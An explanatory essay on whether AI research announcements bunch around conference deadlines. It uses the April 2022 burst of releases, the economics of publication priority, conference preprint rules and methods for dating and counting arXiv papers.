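# Do AI announcements bunch around conference deadlines, and what does their timing say about the pace of progress?

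## The April 2022 burst and the question it raised

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) becomes public through dated announcements, as when researchers post a paper or a company demonstrates a system or puts a new model on sale. Outsiders often judge how fast the field is moving from those dates, because they rarely see inside the laboratories. But researchers and companies choose the dates, and they have reasons to prefer some weeks to others. When unusually many notable announcements fall in a short period (a burst), outsiders have to decide whether the field has sped up or whether results that were coming anyway happened to come out together. Bunching is the tendency of announcements to fall near particular calendar dates more often than they would by chance. A common explanation for it in AI is the timetable of the field's large annual conferences.

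A burst of AI announcements in the first days of April 2022 set off an argument about whether announcements bunch around conference deadlines and what their timing shows about the pace of progress. On 4 April, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. A preprint from the same day, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), introduced SayCan, which lets a robot act on loosely worded, conversational requests. To throw away an apple, for example, a robot has to pick it up, go to the bin and let go. At each step, a language model rates how useful each of the robot's trained skills would be, a second learned function estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed at it, and SayCan picks the skill with the best combined score.

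Two days later, Kahn (2022) reported in *Move over, Photoshop* that OpenAI had built DALL-E 2, which turns a typed phrase such as "a corgi on a beach" into a photorealistic picture. *Socratic Models* (2022), also from April, described a way to combine existing language, image and sound models on new tasks by passing text between them, with no further training. The method raised the score on one image-captioning test from 11.3 to 38.9.

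Alex Irpan, one of SayCan's authors, also called the week busy in a blog post and added Chinchilla, a language model from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, to the list. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. PaLM had improved on some tasks by far more than results from smaller models had suggested. Irpan saw no sign of a ceiling in either model and wrote that nobody was willing to predict what new abilities the next one would have.

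Not Relevant, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, went much further in a post titled *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The "fire alarm" would have been a public signal for members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds a lot of work on AI risk, to change course together. From "the past week's worth of papers", Not Relevant concluded that there was a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within 3 to 7 years.

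Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) reproduced the post's four links. Two went to PaLM and DALL-E 2, and the others went to Twitter threads by the robotics researchers Andy Zeng and Karol Hausman, most likely about *Socratic Models* and SayCan. When asked in the comments why these works justified such a large change of mind, Not Relevant answered that together they contained much of what was needed to build something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, for the real world, and that joining the pieces might take five years of parallel research.

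On 10 April Not Relevant added a note at the top of the post. It called the post rash and ill-conceived, apologised, and withdrew the call for a fire alarm. It did not withdraw the probability of roughly human-level AI. (By then Barnett (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, had offered, with Tamay Besiroglu, to bet against the post's claim, a bet that both men conceded in 2023.)

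In a brief exchange within a long comment thread, one commenter found the week's progress upsetting, and another found it upsetting that people were already measuring progress in weeks. David Manheim replied that announcements of progress tend to clump before the major AI conferences. Ben Pace asked how much that had contributed to the recent releases, and whether they were for an upcoming conference.

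Manheim replied that the idea had come from someone working in machine learning, but he could not find a major deadline that the April results would have been meant for, so perhaps it was not a useful explanation. He added that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, were about to open, and the researchers might have been aiming for that or might have gone public beforehand to claim credit for being first. He said he would be interested in comparing the release dates of earlier big advances with the conference calendar.

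### The conference year

Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, which accept papers all year, but machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and each has one submission deadline a year for its main programme. The dates below come from NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2022) and *Main Conference Paper Submission* (2022). The last column counts from PaLM's announcement on 4 April.

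| Date in 2022 | Step | Weeks after PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Submission site opens | 2 |
| 16 May | Abstracts due | 6 |
| 19 May | Full papers due (the submission deadline) | 6 |
| 26 July to 19 August | Authors answer the reviews; reviewers discuss | 16 to 20 |
| 14 September | Authors learn whether the paper is in | 23 |
| 12 October | Final versions due (the camera-ready deadline) | 27 |
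| 28 November to 9 December | Conference | 34 to 36 |

Authors register a title and abstract, and three days later they submit the full paper, at most nine pages plus references, with their names removed. Other researchers review it over the summer. Authors have a week to respond to the reviews, and then discuss the paper with the reviewers. If the paper is accepted, its authors have four weeks to prepare the camera-ready version. They present it about seven weeks after that, often with a poster.

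So Manheim was right that no deadline matched. The NeurIPS full-paper deadline, on 19 May, came 45 days after PaLM and 43 days after DALL-E 2. The ICML deadline, usually in late January, was even further away. The NeurIPS site opened closer to the two announcements, on 16 April, but that put no pressure on anyone, since a paper submitted that day had no advantage over one submitted at the deadline.

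The venues where the papers were eventually published also give the deadline theory little support. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2023) appeared in a journal, SayCan (Ichter, Brohan and colleagues) at the Conference on Robot Learning, and *Socratic Models* at ICLR in 2023. Chinchilla, which was on Irpan's list but which Not Relevant had not cited, did go to NeurIPS 2022. This is weak evidence, though, because NeurIPS rejects most submissions and authors commonly send a rejected paper to the next suitable conference, so a paper may not have appeared at the venue its authors had in mind in April.

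### Preprints, and why the conference comes late

None of these authors had to wait for a conference to make their work public, because they could release it as a preprint, a paper shared before or without peer review. Machine learning researchers usually post preprints on arXiv, a free online server whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research but do not referee it. Preprints normally appear there within days of submission.

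The conferences tolerate this, even though it fits poorly with anonymous review. Under the 2022 NeurIPS rules, authors could post a preprint under their own names and publicise it on social media without risking rejection. Organisers told reviewers not to look for such preprints. An author could therefore announce a paper weeks before the submission deadline, on the day itself, during the summer review period, after acceptance in September, or with the camera-ready version in October. Anyone testing whether announcements follow the conference calendar has to specify which of these dates they mean, because "before the conference" covers most of the year.

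Many papers are old news by the time of the conference. NeurIPS (2022) listed the Chinchilla paper in its awards announcement, with a poster session on 29 November, but Irpan had discussed the paper more than seven months earlier. In *AI's top research conference morphed into a recruiting extravaganza*, Lazzaro (2023) reported one attendee's view that many of the NeurIPS papers, submitted by a May deadline, were "ancient news" by December. According to Lazzaro, companies treated the event mainly as a place to hire people.

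*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that the AI conference system is unsustainable, says work is often outdated by the time its authors present it. A rejected paper has to wait for another round, and by then it may no longer be novel enough to get in. The wait from abstract deadline to conference has grown at NeurIPS, from 28 weeks in 2022 to about 31 in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) set its abstract deadline for 4 May and the opening of its first site, in Sydney, for 6 December.

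*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 research records and found that the newest AI model a record named was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. In most of the records, at least one of the model families tested already had a successor. The paper used a hand-picked sample, so nine months is not an average for the field, and it includes the time taken to run and write up each study as well as any time in review. Still, the finding suggests that a paper's results are a poor guide to what the best systems could do on the day it was published.

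This affects how to read Manheim's remark. Researchers who can post a preprint at any time have no reason to hold a result until the conference in December. If conferences do cause announcements to cluster, they probably cluster around dates when researchers have to finish something, especially the submission deadline in May.

### Three claims in one remark

People who say that AI announcements cluster before conferences are usually telling someone to calm down. They do this by treating three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence.

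One is that announcements bunch at all. A single busy week cannot establish this, because chance alone produces busy weeks. If notable results arrived independently, at an average of one a week and with no favoured dates, a week with four or more would still occur about once a year, and everybody would talk about that week. The April results were also not independent of one another. Three of the four works Not Relevant cited came from Google, and Zeng worked on both *Socratic Models* and SayCan. Colleagues who share projects and employers may well finish or announce things at about the same time regardless of the conference calendar. Showing that announcements bunch requires a list of many announcements over several years, compiled without first picking out the exciting weeks.

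A separate claim is that conference deadlines cause the bunching. Announcements could also cluster because of a rival's launch or a company's own event, and the clusters would look much the same to someone reading the news. April 2022 is a poor example for the deadline theory, given the six-week gap. Manheim's suggestion about priority could reconcile the gap with the theory, but it would make the theory hard to test. If a paper counts as deadline-driven when it appears at the deadline, and also when it appears some unspecified time earlier because its authors wanted to be first, then hardly any date in the spring could count against the theory. A real test would fix the window in advance, say the two weeks before the deadline, and check whether it holds more announcements than other two-week periods do.

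The most important claim for a forecaster is that bunching should change what an observer believes about the pace of progress. This does not follow automatically from the other two claims. A deadline that draws results into May takes them out of the neighbouring weeks and leaves the year's total roughly unchanged. Somebody who took the busiest week as the new normal rate would therefore overestimate the pace, and the clumping reply would be a fair correction. A week is too short a unit in any case. Irpan wrote that the team behind SayCan had been developing it for about a year, so its appearance on 4 April is very little evidence of what the field had achieved since March.

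But Not Relevant's case rested largely on what the systems could do. A language model could now help a robot plan, and models trained separately could work together without retraining. Both facts would hold even if every author had been rushing for the same deadline. Someone who saw the four works one at a time, over four months, would have had the same grounds for thinking that the pieces of a more capable system were nearly in place, but not the impression of a sudden acceleration.

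## Why researchers publish when they do

When David Manheim could not find a deadline to match the April 2022 results, he suggested that the researchers might have gone public early to claim credit for being first. Scientists call this credit priority, and they say a researcher has been scooped when someone else publishes the same result sooner. Researchers who want priority have a reason to hurry whether or not a conference is near, so priority could explain the timing instead of deadlines or together with them.

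The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote in 1957 that a scientist's only property right in a result is other people's recognition that the scientist produced it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) starts from that remark. Researchers can rarely sell a basic finding, since anyone can use it once it is public, so credit provides much of the incentive that profit provides elsewhere.

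In 1994, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave a reason why so much of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Hill and Stein summarise it as a problem of verification. A team that publishes second cannot prove that it would have reached the result without help from the first paper. The first team is the only one that readers can be sure did not copy.

The priority rule encourages disclosure because researchers earn this credit only by making their results public, but they still have to choose when to do so. *Prepublication disclosure of scientific results* (2018), a survey of 7,103 faculty researchers in nine fields, found that in seven of the fields most scientists disclosed results before publication. They wanted feedback, credit and collaborators. In some fields they also wanted to deter others from working on the same problem, which is a reason to announce a project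 well before it is finished.

### What scooping costs

The harm from losing a race to publish is hard to measure, because a beaten team often drops its project and leaves no public record of it. Hill and Stein addressed this problem by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules. Researchers must deposit a structure there before a journal will publish their paper on it. The deposit stays secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later, or becomes public after a year if no paper appears. The archive therefore includes finished projects that never reached a journal.

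Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams independently deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either deposit became public. The winner was the team whose structure was released first. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden did, and the archive released it two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

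Both teams had already finished, so the order of release depended a lot on luck, such as whether a reviewer was slow. Teams from highly ranked universities were somewhat more likely to release first, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimates.

The losers did better than is commonly believed in science. While 88% of winners published, losers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so. Their chance of reaching one of ten leading journals fell by 6 percentage points, from 32%. They received 21% fewer citations over five years, but still got 44% of the pair's combined total. Most of the lost citations seem to result from editors' decisions. When both papers reached ranked journals, the loss was 16%, and it shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal.

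Structural biologists who answered a survey overestimated both the risk of being scooped and the harm it does. The 822 respondents (about 9% of those invited) put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, compared with about 3% in the data, and expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped. Their fear has some basis, since scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices 34% fewer. But researchers act on what they expect, so they probably hurry more than the actual risk and harm justify.

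These figures are only a rough guide to machine learning. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it adds little. Two teams rarely build the same AI system, so being scooped should do less harm in AI. But AI researchers post preprints all year, so a rival's paper can appear on any day, whereas 80% of the surveyed biologists rarely or never circulated preprints.

### A model of the race

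Charles Darwin faced the problem in 1856, when he learned of a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace. He wanted to write a complete account of natural selection, but a short paper would have secured his claim sooner. He kept working until 1858, when Wallace sent him another paper that convinced him he was about to lose priority. The Linnean Society heard papers by both men that July.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models the choice of when to publish mathematically. Two researchers work on the same problem. Each has a breakthrough at a random time and keeps it secret, so neither knows whether the other has had one. Each then decides how long to keep improving the work before publishing.

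Let *m* be this delay and *L(m)* the value of a paper that comes out first after waiting that long. Whoever publishes second gets nothing. A raw idea is worth nothing, so *L(0)* is zero. The value rises as the work improves, peaks, and then falls because further polishing no longer makes up for the wait.

A researcher without a rival would publish at the peak. Now suppose that each researcher's breakthrough arrives at a constant rate λ, a fixed chance per month for as long as it has not yet happened. In equilibrium both choose the same delay, so each faces a rival who publishes at rate λ. Waiting a short time *dt* adds *L′(m)dt* to the value of the paper, but it also brings a chance λ*dt* of losing the whole value *L(m)*. The researcher publishes when the gain and the expected loss are equal:

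*L′(m) / L(m) = λ*

The left side is the percentage by which the paper gains value each month. A researcher keeps working while that percentage is higher than the monthly chance that the rival publishes. The paper stops gaining value at its peak, so any chance that the rival publishes leads the researcher to publish before then.

A made-up value curve, *L(m) = m·e^(−m/12)* with *m* in months, shows how large the effect can be. The value peaks after a year, and the condition becomes *1/m = 1/12 + λ*. A lone researcher waits 12 months. Both rivals wait six months if breakthroughs take 12 months on average, and three months if breakthroughs take four.

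The assumption that the loser gets nothing is too harsh, since Hill and Stein estimate the loser's share at 44%. Suppose instead that a beaten researcher publishes at once and loses only part of the paper's value. If breakthroughs take 12 months on average, a researcher who expects the actual loss of 21% delays publication by about ten months, while one who expects the 59% loss that biologists feared delays it by seven and a half. In this example, exaggerated fear alone brings a paper forward by more than two months.

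Bobtcheff and colleagues also let the rate of breakthroughs change over time. When it rises, researchers face a greater risk that a rival will publish first, so they publish sooner, with less finished work, unless they also get better at developing their ideas. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore warn against treating a rising number of patents as a sign of more productive research, since it may only reflect stronger competition. The same caution applies to a rising number of AI papers.

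Evidence for this trade-off between speed and quality comes from *Race to the Bottom*, in which Hill and Stein tested a related model on protein structures. Stein (2021) reports that the structures with the most scientific potential attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, as expected if fear of rivals caused it. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), scientists in the most competitive races deposited their findings two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins.

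The model doesn't include conferences, but its results suggest why a conference could easily shift publication dates. In the example with a six-month delay, a researcher who publishes a month early or late loses less than 2% of the expected payoff, because the changes in the paper's quality and in the risk of losing the race almost cancel out. If a particular date offered even a small advantage, many researchers would find it worth moving a paper by a few weeks to meet it.

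### How the conferences handle rivals and preprints

Conference rules create several such dates. The rules below come from the NeurIPS 2026 main-track handbook, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* and the ICLR 2027 author guidelines.

| Conference | Recent work by rivals | Preprints | Double submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers do not reject a paper over work that appeared online after 1 March; authors should still cite and discuss it | Allowed under the authors' names, but "aggressive advertising" during review may break the rules | Authors may not submit the work to another archival venue during review |
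| ICML 2026 | Authors need not discuss work made public less than two months before the full-paper deadline | The authors' own preprint does not count as earlier work | Related ICML submissions by the same authors count as earlier work, and authors must cite them |
| ICLR 2027 | The author guidelines give no cut-off date | Allowed before and during review | Authors may not submit the same or a very similar paper elsewhere in parallel |

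NeurIPS set its 2026 deadline for full papers on 6 May, and rival work posted after 1 March, 66 days earlier, does not count against a submission. A competitor who posts in April therefore cannot get a May submission rejected merely by being first. This matters because editors accounted for most of the loss from being scooped in structural biology. Some fear of being scooped should remain, since readers may still credit whoever appeared first. An author who wants a preprint to count against rivals at NeurIPS has to post it by 1 March.

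This weakens Manheim's suggestion about priority. Under a cut-off like today's, PaLM's April announcement would have come too late to block a competing NeurIPS submission, though early enough to reach the public first.

The NeurIPS organisers want authors to have "the date-stamp of a public preprint" without giving up anonymous review. Given the warning about advertising, it is safest for an author who wants a lot of attention to seek it before submission or after the decision, even if the preprint goes up in between.

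Authors who would rather keep a rejected paper private have less reason to hold back a preprint at ICLR than at NeurIPS. ICLR opens its reviews to the public on 29 October, announces decisions on 9 December, and then reveals who wrote each submission, including the rejected ones. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors whose papers were rejected choose whether to make theirs public.

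Because of the bans on double submission, authors can submit a paper to only one conference at a time. For NeurIPS 2026, this ties up a paper for 20 weeks, from submission on 6 May to the decision on 24 September. In their study of arXiv use in computer science, Sutton and Gong (2017) call the repeated resubmission of rejected papers "conference ping-pong". Resubmitting this way gathers papers around a few dates and gives authors a good reason to post a preprint in the meantime.

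ICML tightened its rules in 2026 against submitting many small variations on one theme. When authors do this, a count of the papers around a deadline overstates the number of separate results.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, used to restrict preprints much more than it does now. ACL Rolling Review, its shared reviewing system, describes an anonymity period that ran from one month before the deadline until the end of review. During that time, authors could not post or advertise a preprint under their own names. Anyone who had not posted one before the period began had to wait months.

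Such a rule should produce a peak just before the period began and another after the decisions, even if the pace of research didn't change. ACL has since repealed it and lets authors post and discuss non-anonymous preprints at any time. The repeal is a useful test because any peaks the rule caused should have faded afterwards.

### Flag-planting

In 2017 Yoav Goldberg, a language processing researcher, published a blog post criticising a paper on computer-generated text. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) quotes his wider complaint that researchers were using arXiv for "flagplanting", or claiming a contribution before anyone else can. He thought the problem was worst among strong groups, and that they were also getting round peer review. In his view, researchers faced "practically no downside" when they posted work that was often preliminary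 and incomplete.

Defenders of preprints had answers to this, several of which Sutton and Gong set out the same year. Early posting speeds up a field, sometimes so much that follow-on work has appeared in the same conference session as the paper it built on. It also keeps good papers visible through repeated rejections and gives researchers in small groups and poorer countries quick access to new work. Feldman and colleagues add that authors can get comments in time to improve the final version.

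Goldberg and the defenders could both be right, about different papers. Someone who posts mainly to claim an idea first will probably post an unfinished paper and change it a lot later, while someone who posts to share a finished paper has less to change. The posting date alone can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the first version with the published one would help.

Feldman and colleagues studied 4,392 papers from leading computer science conferences and estimated that those posted online before acceptance received 65% more citations in the following year than those posted after it. The estimate adjusts for the conference, the time online and the standing of the most-cited author. But they could not show that early posting caused the difference, because authors may post their best papers early. This may not matter much for the timing of announcements, because an author who believes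 that early posting brings credit will post early whether or not it does.

### When each motive puts a preprint online

The motives predict different dates. The table uses the 2026 NeurIPS calendar and assumes that the authors are aiming for that conference.

| Motive | When the preprint should appear | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping rivals off a problem | As early as possible, on no fixed date | Some rivals may turn to other problems |
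| Making it count as earlier work at NeurIPS | By 1 March | The paper may be less finished |
| Fear of scooping by others with the same deadline | In the last days or weeks before 6 May | The paper may be less finished |
| Finishing the paper for submission | Within days after 6 May | Mostly moves effort between weeks, and may add some |
| Waiting for acceptance | Around 24 September, or with the camera-ready version | None beyond revisions after review |

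The simplest prediction is that preprints peak just after the deadline. Authors have a complete paper by then and can no longer change the submission, so posting it takes little extra effort. PLDI, a conference on programming languages, accepted papers with preprints only if the authors had posted the preprints well before the deadline. Sutton and Gong explain that the organisers wanted to avoid a large batch of arXiv papers just afterwards, which might show reviewers who wrote the submissions they were reviewing.

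Fear of being scooped leads researchers to post preprints before the deadline, partly because they expect many rival preprints just after it. A researcher who knows that rivals will all have finished papers in early May can beat them by posting at the end of April. Bobtcheff and colleagues use similar reasoning in a proof, where they argue that if one of two researchers were likely to publish at a particular moment, the other would never publish at that moment or just after it. Because the danger comes from rivals who are finishing for the same date, it does not explain a preprint posted six weeks earlier, when most of those rivals are still running experiments.

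Authors who wait for acceptance before posting a paper may want to protect anonymous review, or they may fear spreading a mistake or facing retaliation from a reviewer with a conflict of interest. Most of these reasons no longer apply once the conference accepts the paper. Some authors will post it that week and others will revise it first, so the peak in postings after acceptance should be lower and wider than the one after a submission deadline.

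Dates alone don't always distinguish these motives, because the conference calendars overlap. ICLR's submission deadline is in September, close to when NeurIPS announces its decisions, so a preprint from late September might be a new submission to ICLR or a paper that NeurIPS has just accepted.

### Moving a date and changing the work

Waiting for a paper to be accepted before releasing it is the clearest example of a choice that affects only the release date. Research finished in May, for example, might not become public until September, so a September peak caused by such delays is not evidence that researchers achieved more that month.

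A submission deadline can both change when work gets done and increase how much gets done. Some of the work done in the last weeks before it would have happened later anyway, and people often slow down afterwards. But a deadline can also make someone finish a project that would otherwise have stalled, which adds a result to the year's total. To tell how much of the peak is extra work, one would have to count papers in the following weeks too, and see whether they fall as far below their usual level as the peak rose above it.

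Fear of rivals leads researchers to publish sooner, with less in each paper. A promising topic also attracts more teams, some of which duplicate each other's work, so a burst of papers may contain the same advance twice. Scooped teams sometimes do more work as a result. Hill and Stein found that teams scooped after collecting their data, but before depositing a protein structure, took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after depositing. The teams scooped earlier tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does.

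A race can also make effort itself uneven. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a race in which results arrive some time after the investment that produced them. When the lag is long enough, competitors alternate between periods of investment and complete breaks. Work would then come in waves with no conference involved. (Companies that sell AI models race each other too, but they have product launches to think about as well.)

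A motive that affects only the timing of publication can still distort yearly counts for a while. Suppose researchers in a field produce 100 results a month and usually wait six months before publishing each one. If they become more afraid of being scooped and cut the wait to three months over the course of a year, they will publish 15 months' worth of results that year, or 1,500 papers instead of 1,200. The count would rise by 25% and then fall back to 1,200 the next year, even though researchers had been making discoveries at the same rate throughout.

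## How to build a dated list and test it for bunching

Different motives for publishing would produce peaks on different dates, some only days apart. To find out which peaks exist, someone has to collect many announcements, date each one to the day and compare the dates with the conference calendar. The statistics are fairly easy. Mistakes are more likely in deciding which announcements to include and which date to give each one.

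### What goes on the list

A list written from memory will contain bursts whether or not announcements bunch, because people remember busy weeks. It is safer to write down a rule for which announcements count, apply it to several years, and only then look at the dates. But every rule favours some announcements over others, and some of these biases can look like a conference effect.

One option is to take the most-cited papers of each year, much as the research group NLLG does for its list of top AI papers. But in a simple ranking made at the end of December, a paper from early January has had eleven months longer to collect citations than one from early December, so the ranking will contain too many January papers. Counting each paper's citations over its own first twelve months fixes this, but it means waiting a year. Even then, the ranking may include too few papers posted after acceptance,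 because Feldman and colleagues found that these received fewer citations than papers posted before it. This may make the peak after acceptance look smaller than it is.

The other ready-made source is a database of AI models kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. It held 3,545 models in June 2026. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model counts as notable if it meets any of six criteria, each with its own bias.

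| Criterion | Likely effect on a test for bunching |
|---|---|
| More than 5,000 citations | Recent years look thin, because their papers have had less time |
| Training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the most expensive model's cost if that is more | Adds large companies' models, whose dates may follow product launches |
| More than a million monthly users | Adds products, and only the successful ones |
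| Best model of its time at a task, usually shown on a recognised benchmark | If two rivals publish in the same week, the weaker may drop out, which hides bunching |
| Historical significance | Relies on hindsight, so a famous burst may gain entries |
| Staff judgement that a model is equally notable | Outsiders cannot repeat the selection |

Epoch's staff find models partly by going through highly cited papers from top conferences, so the database probably overrepresents conference papers. Any deadline pattern in it may therefore be stronger than in the field as a whole. Staff add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add the others, so an analyst should leave out the last several months to avoid showing a false slowdown.

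The criteria can change too. A description on Epoch AI's data page still gives the citation threshold as 1,000. An analyst should save a dated copy of the database and use it throughout, because downloading a new one after a disappointing result is another way of choosing the list by its outcome.

Finally, the rule should cover related works, such as the three from Google in April 2022. Counting results that one team announces together as a single event keeps the team's schedule from being mistaken for a pattern in the whole field.

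### Which date to use

An AI system can have at least three plausible dates: when the first version of its paper appeared on arXiv, when the company published a blog post, and when the public could use it. The earliest is best for testing whether announcements bunch, because that is when outsiders learned of the result. The arXiv date is better for testing the effect of conference deadlines, because it is the date a deadline is most likely to affect. The capability date, when the developer first had the system working, may be much earlier than all three. The analyst has to use the same kind of date for every entry.

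According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the "Publication date" in its database may be the date of publication, announcement or release. If the staff know only the month, they enter the 15th, and if they know only the year, they enter 1 July. Using the 15th is a problem because some conferences have deadlines that day. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* set the deadline for full papers on 15 May, so a model known only to date from May 2025 would appear in the database on the day of the deadline. AAAI, another large AI conference, had its deadline on 15 August in both 2023 and 2024. An analyst should check the original source for every entry dated 1 July or the 15th of any month, and drop those that remain uncertain.

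A mistake from February 2026 shows how much the choice of date can matter. Peter Woit, who writes a blog about theoretical physics, suspected that AI agents were starting to flood hep-th, arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) reported that submissions had nearly doubled. He had used arXiv's search page, which by default dates papers by their most recent version. After a reader, Jerry Ling, pointed this out, Woit posted new counts by original submission date.

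| Period | Count by latest revision, compared with a year earlier | Count by original date, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 780 to 1,192 (up 53%) | 815 to 855 (up 5%) |
| January 2026 | 659 to 1,137 (up 73%) | 544 to 617 (up 13%) |
| 1 to 15 February 2026 | 333 to 581 (up 74%) | 276 to 311 (up 13%) |

In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang had an AI agent repeat Woit's searches. The agent reproduced Woit's first numbers within minutes, but most of the doubling disappeared when the agent switched to original dates.

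The search by latest revision gives each paper only one date, which moves forward with each revision. A paper posted in March 2024 and revised in December 2025 counts toward December 2025 instead of March 2024. Older months have therefore lost most of their own papers and gained revised papers from earlier months. The newest months have also gained revised papers, but they have not yet lost their own papers.

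*Curious trends in arXiv submission data* (Fowlie, 2026) simulates a field with a constant submission rate. Researchers submit about 250 papers a month for five years and revise each one about six months later. When papers are counted by the date of their latest revision, an old month has about 250 papers. The newest month has about 500, because it includes 250 new papers and 250 revised ones. The few months before it are nearly as high, and the excess disappears only about nine months back. Whenever someone searches by latest revision date, submissions will seem to have doubled recently.

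The same error could create a false conference effect. Authors often replace a preprint with the camera-ready version, so a search by latest revision would date many NeurIPS papers to October instead of May.

Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026) counts hep-th submissions by original date and finds a much smaller increase in February than he first reported, but a real rise later in the year. By the summer, submissions were running about a third above previous years, and August was 49% above the previous August.

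### What monthly counts can show

Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, used a regression to look for changes in arXiv's growth. An AI agent gathered the data and did the analysis under his direction. The regression splits the number of papers in a month, *N*, into several parts:

*ln N = a + bt + Σ cⱼ·max(0, t − τⱼ) + sₖ + w·ln(W / 21.75) + ε*

Here *t* is time in years. Because the equation uses the logarithm of *N*, each part raises or lowers the count by a percentage.

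| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a + bt* | Steady exponential growth |
| *cⱼ·max(0, t − τⱼ)* | A break: growth becomes faster or slower from date *τⱼ* onwards |
| *sₖ* | How far calendar month *k* usually lies above or below January |
| *w·ln(W / 21.75)* | The effect of having *W* weekdays in the month, where the average is 21.75 |
| *ε* | Whatever the other parts leave unexplained |

A month has between 20 and 23 weekdays, and Contaldi estimated *w* at 0.87 for arXiv as a whole. A month with 23 weekdays should therefore have about 13% more papers than one with 20, even if researchers work at the same pace. Someone comparing one May with the next could mistake that difference for a change in pace.

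Contaldi fitted the equation to data from January 2010 onwards and placed two breaks by hand, in April 2020 and April 2021, to allow for the pandemic. He then used a computer to try every month as the date of a further break. He decided whether to include each break using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls when an equation fits better and rises with each extra parameter. Adding one break lowered the score by 83, and adding a second lowered it by another 41, but adding a third always raised it.

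The first of the two breaks was in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and came from the growth of AI research. From 2022 to late 2025, computer science papers increased by 24% a year, while other papers increased by 8%, close to arXiv's long-run rate of 9%. The second break was between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could carry out long tasks on their own. This growth was mostly outside AI research. Papers outside computer science rose 17% above their earlier trend, and mathematics papers 27% above theirs, but arXiv's main AI category did not rise above its trend. arXiv received a record 40,363 papers in September 2026.

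Contaldi argues that the new AI tools caused the later break. His main evidence is its timing and the fact that it was largest in fields where people can do all their research at a desk. He acknowledges that another change affecting the same fields could produce a similar break, and that a count of papers cannot show whether they contain more established results.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each submitter post at most two new papers a month, which complicates any future test for bunching around deadlines. If one person uploads three papers for a team in the same week of May, the third now has to wait until June or go through a colleague's account.

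### Why deadlines that move are useful

Contaldi was interested in growth, so he used the month effects, *sₖ*, to remove anything that recurs every year. As he notes, this includes the pattern of university terms. It also includes conference deadlines, as long as they stay in the same month. If May is always a busy month for machine learning papers, the reason could be the NeurIPS deadline or the end of teaching, which gives researchers time to write. The equation has only one number for May, so it cannot separate the two causes.

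A deadline that moves makes it possible to separate them. Suppose the NeurIPS deadline raises the logarithm of the count by *g* in whichever month it falls. In years with a June deadline, the logarithm for June exceeds the one for May by

*s(June) − s(May) + g*

In years with a May deadline, the difference is

*s(June) − s(May) − g*

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves *2g*. The seasonal effects cancel because terms begin and end on about the same dates each year, regardless of when NeurIPS sets its deadline. For example, if the difference was 0.10 in the June years and −0.06 in the May years, then *2g* is 0.16 and *g* is 0.08. The deadline would add about 8% to its month, and the seasonal gap between May and June would be 2%.

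The NeurIPS deadline moved from June to May. *Conference submission times*, a collection of authors' submission receipts, covers the conferences of 2003 to 2008, when the deadlines fell in June (8 June in 2007, for example). The 2014 call for papers, *Neural Information Processing Systems Conference and Workshops*, still lists a deadline of 6 June. The 2022 and 2025 deadlines were in May.

The June years are a poor match for the present because machine learning researchers posted far less on arXiv then, and new conferences have since changed the rest of the calendar. Smaller deadline shifts between recent years are more useful, as long as the analyst counts papers by day instead of by month. The table uses dates from ML Cloud, a computing service for researchers in Tübingen, including its list for 2023 and 2024, as well as from a blog's list called *Conference dates* and the conferences'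 own pages.

| Conference | Recent deadlines for full papers | Largest difference in calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 15 February 2025, 5 January 2026 | 41 days |
| AAAI | 15 August 2023, 15 August 2024, 28 July 2026 | 18 days |
| NeurIPS | 19 May 2022, 22 May 2024, 15 May 2025, 6 May 2026 | 16 days |
| ICLR | 28 September 2023, 1 October 2024, 25 September 2026 | 6 days |
| ICML | 1 February 2024, 30 January 2025, 28 January 2026 | 4 days |
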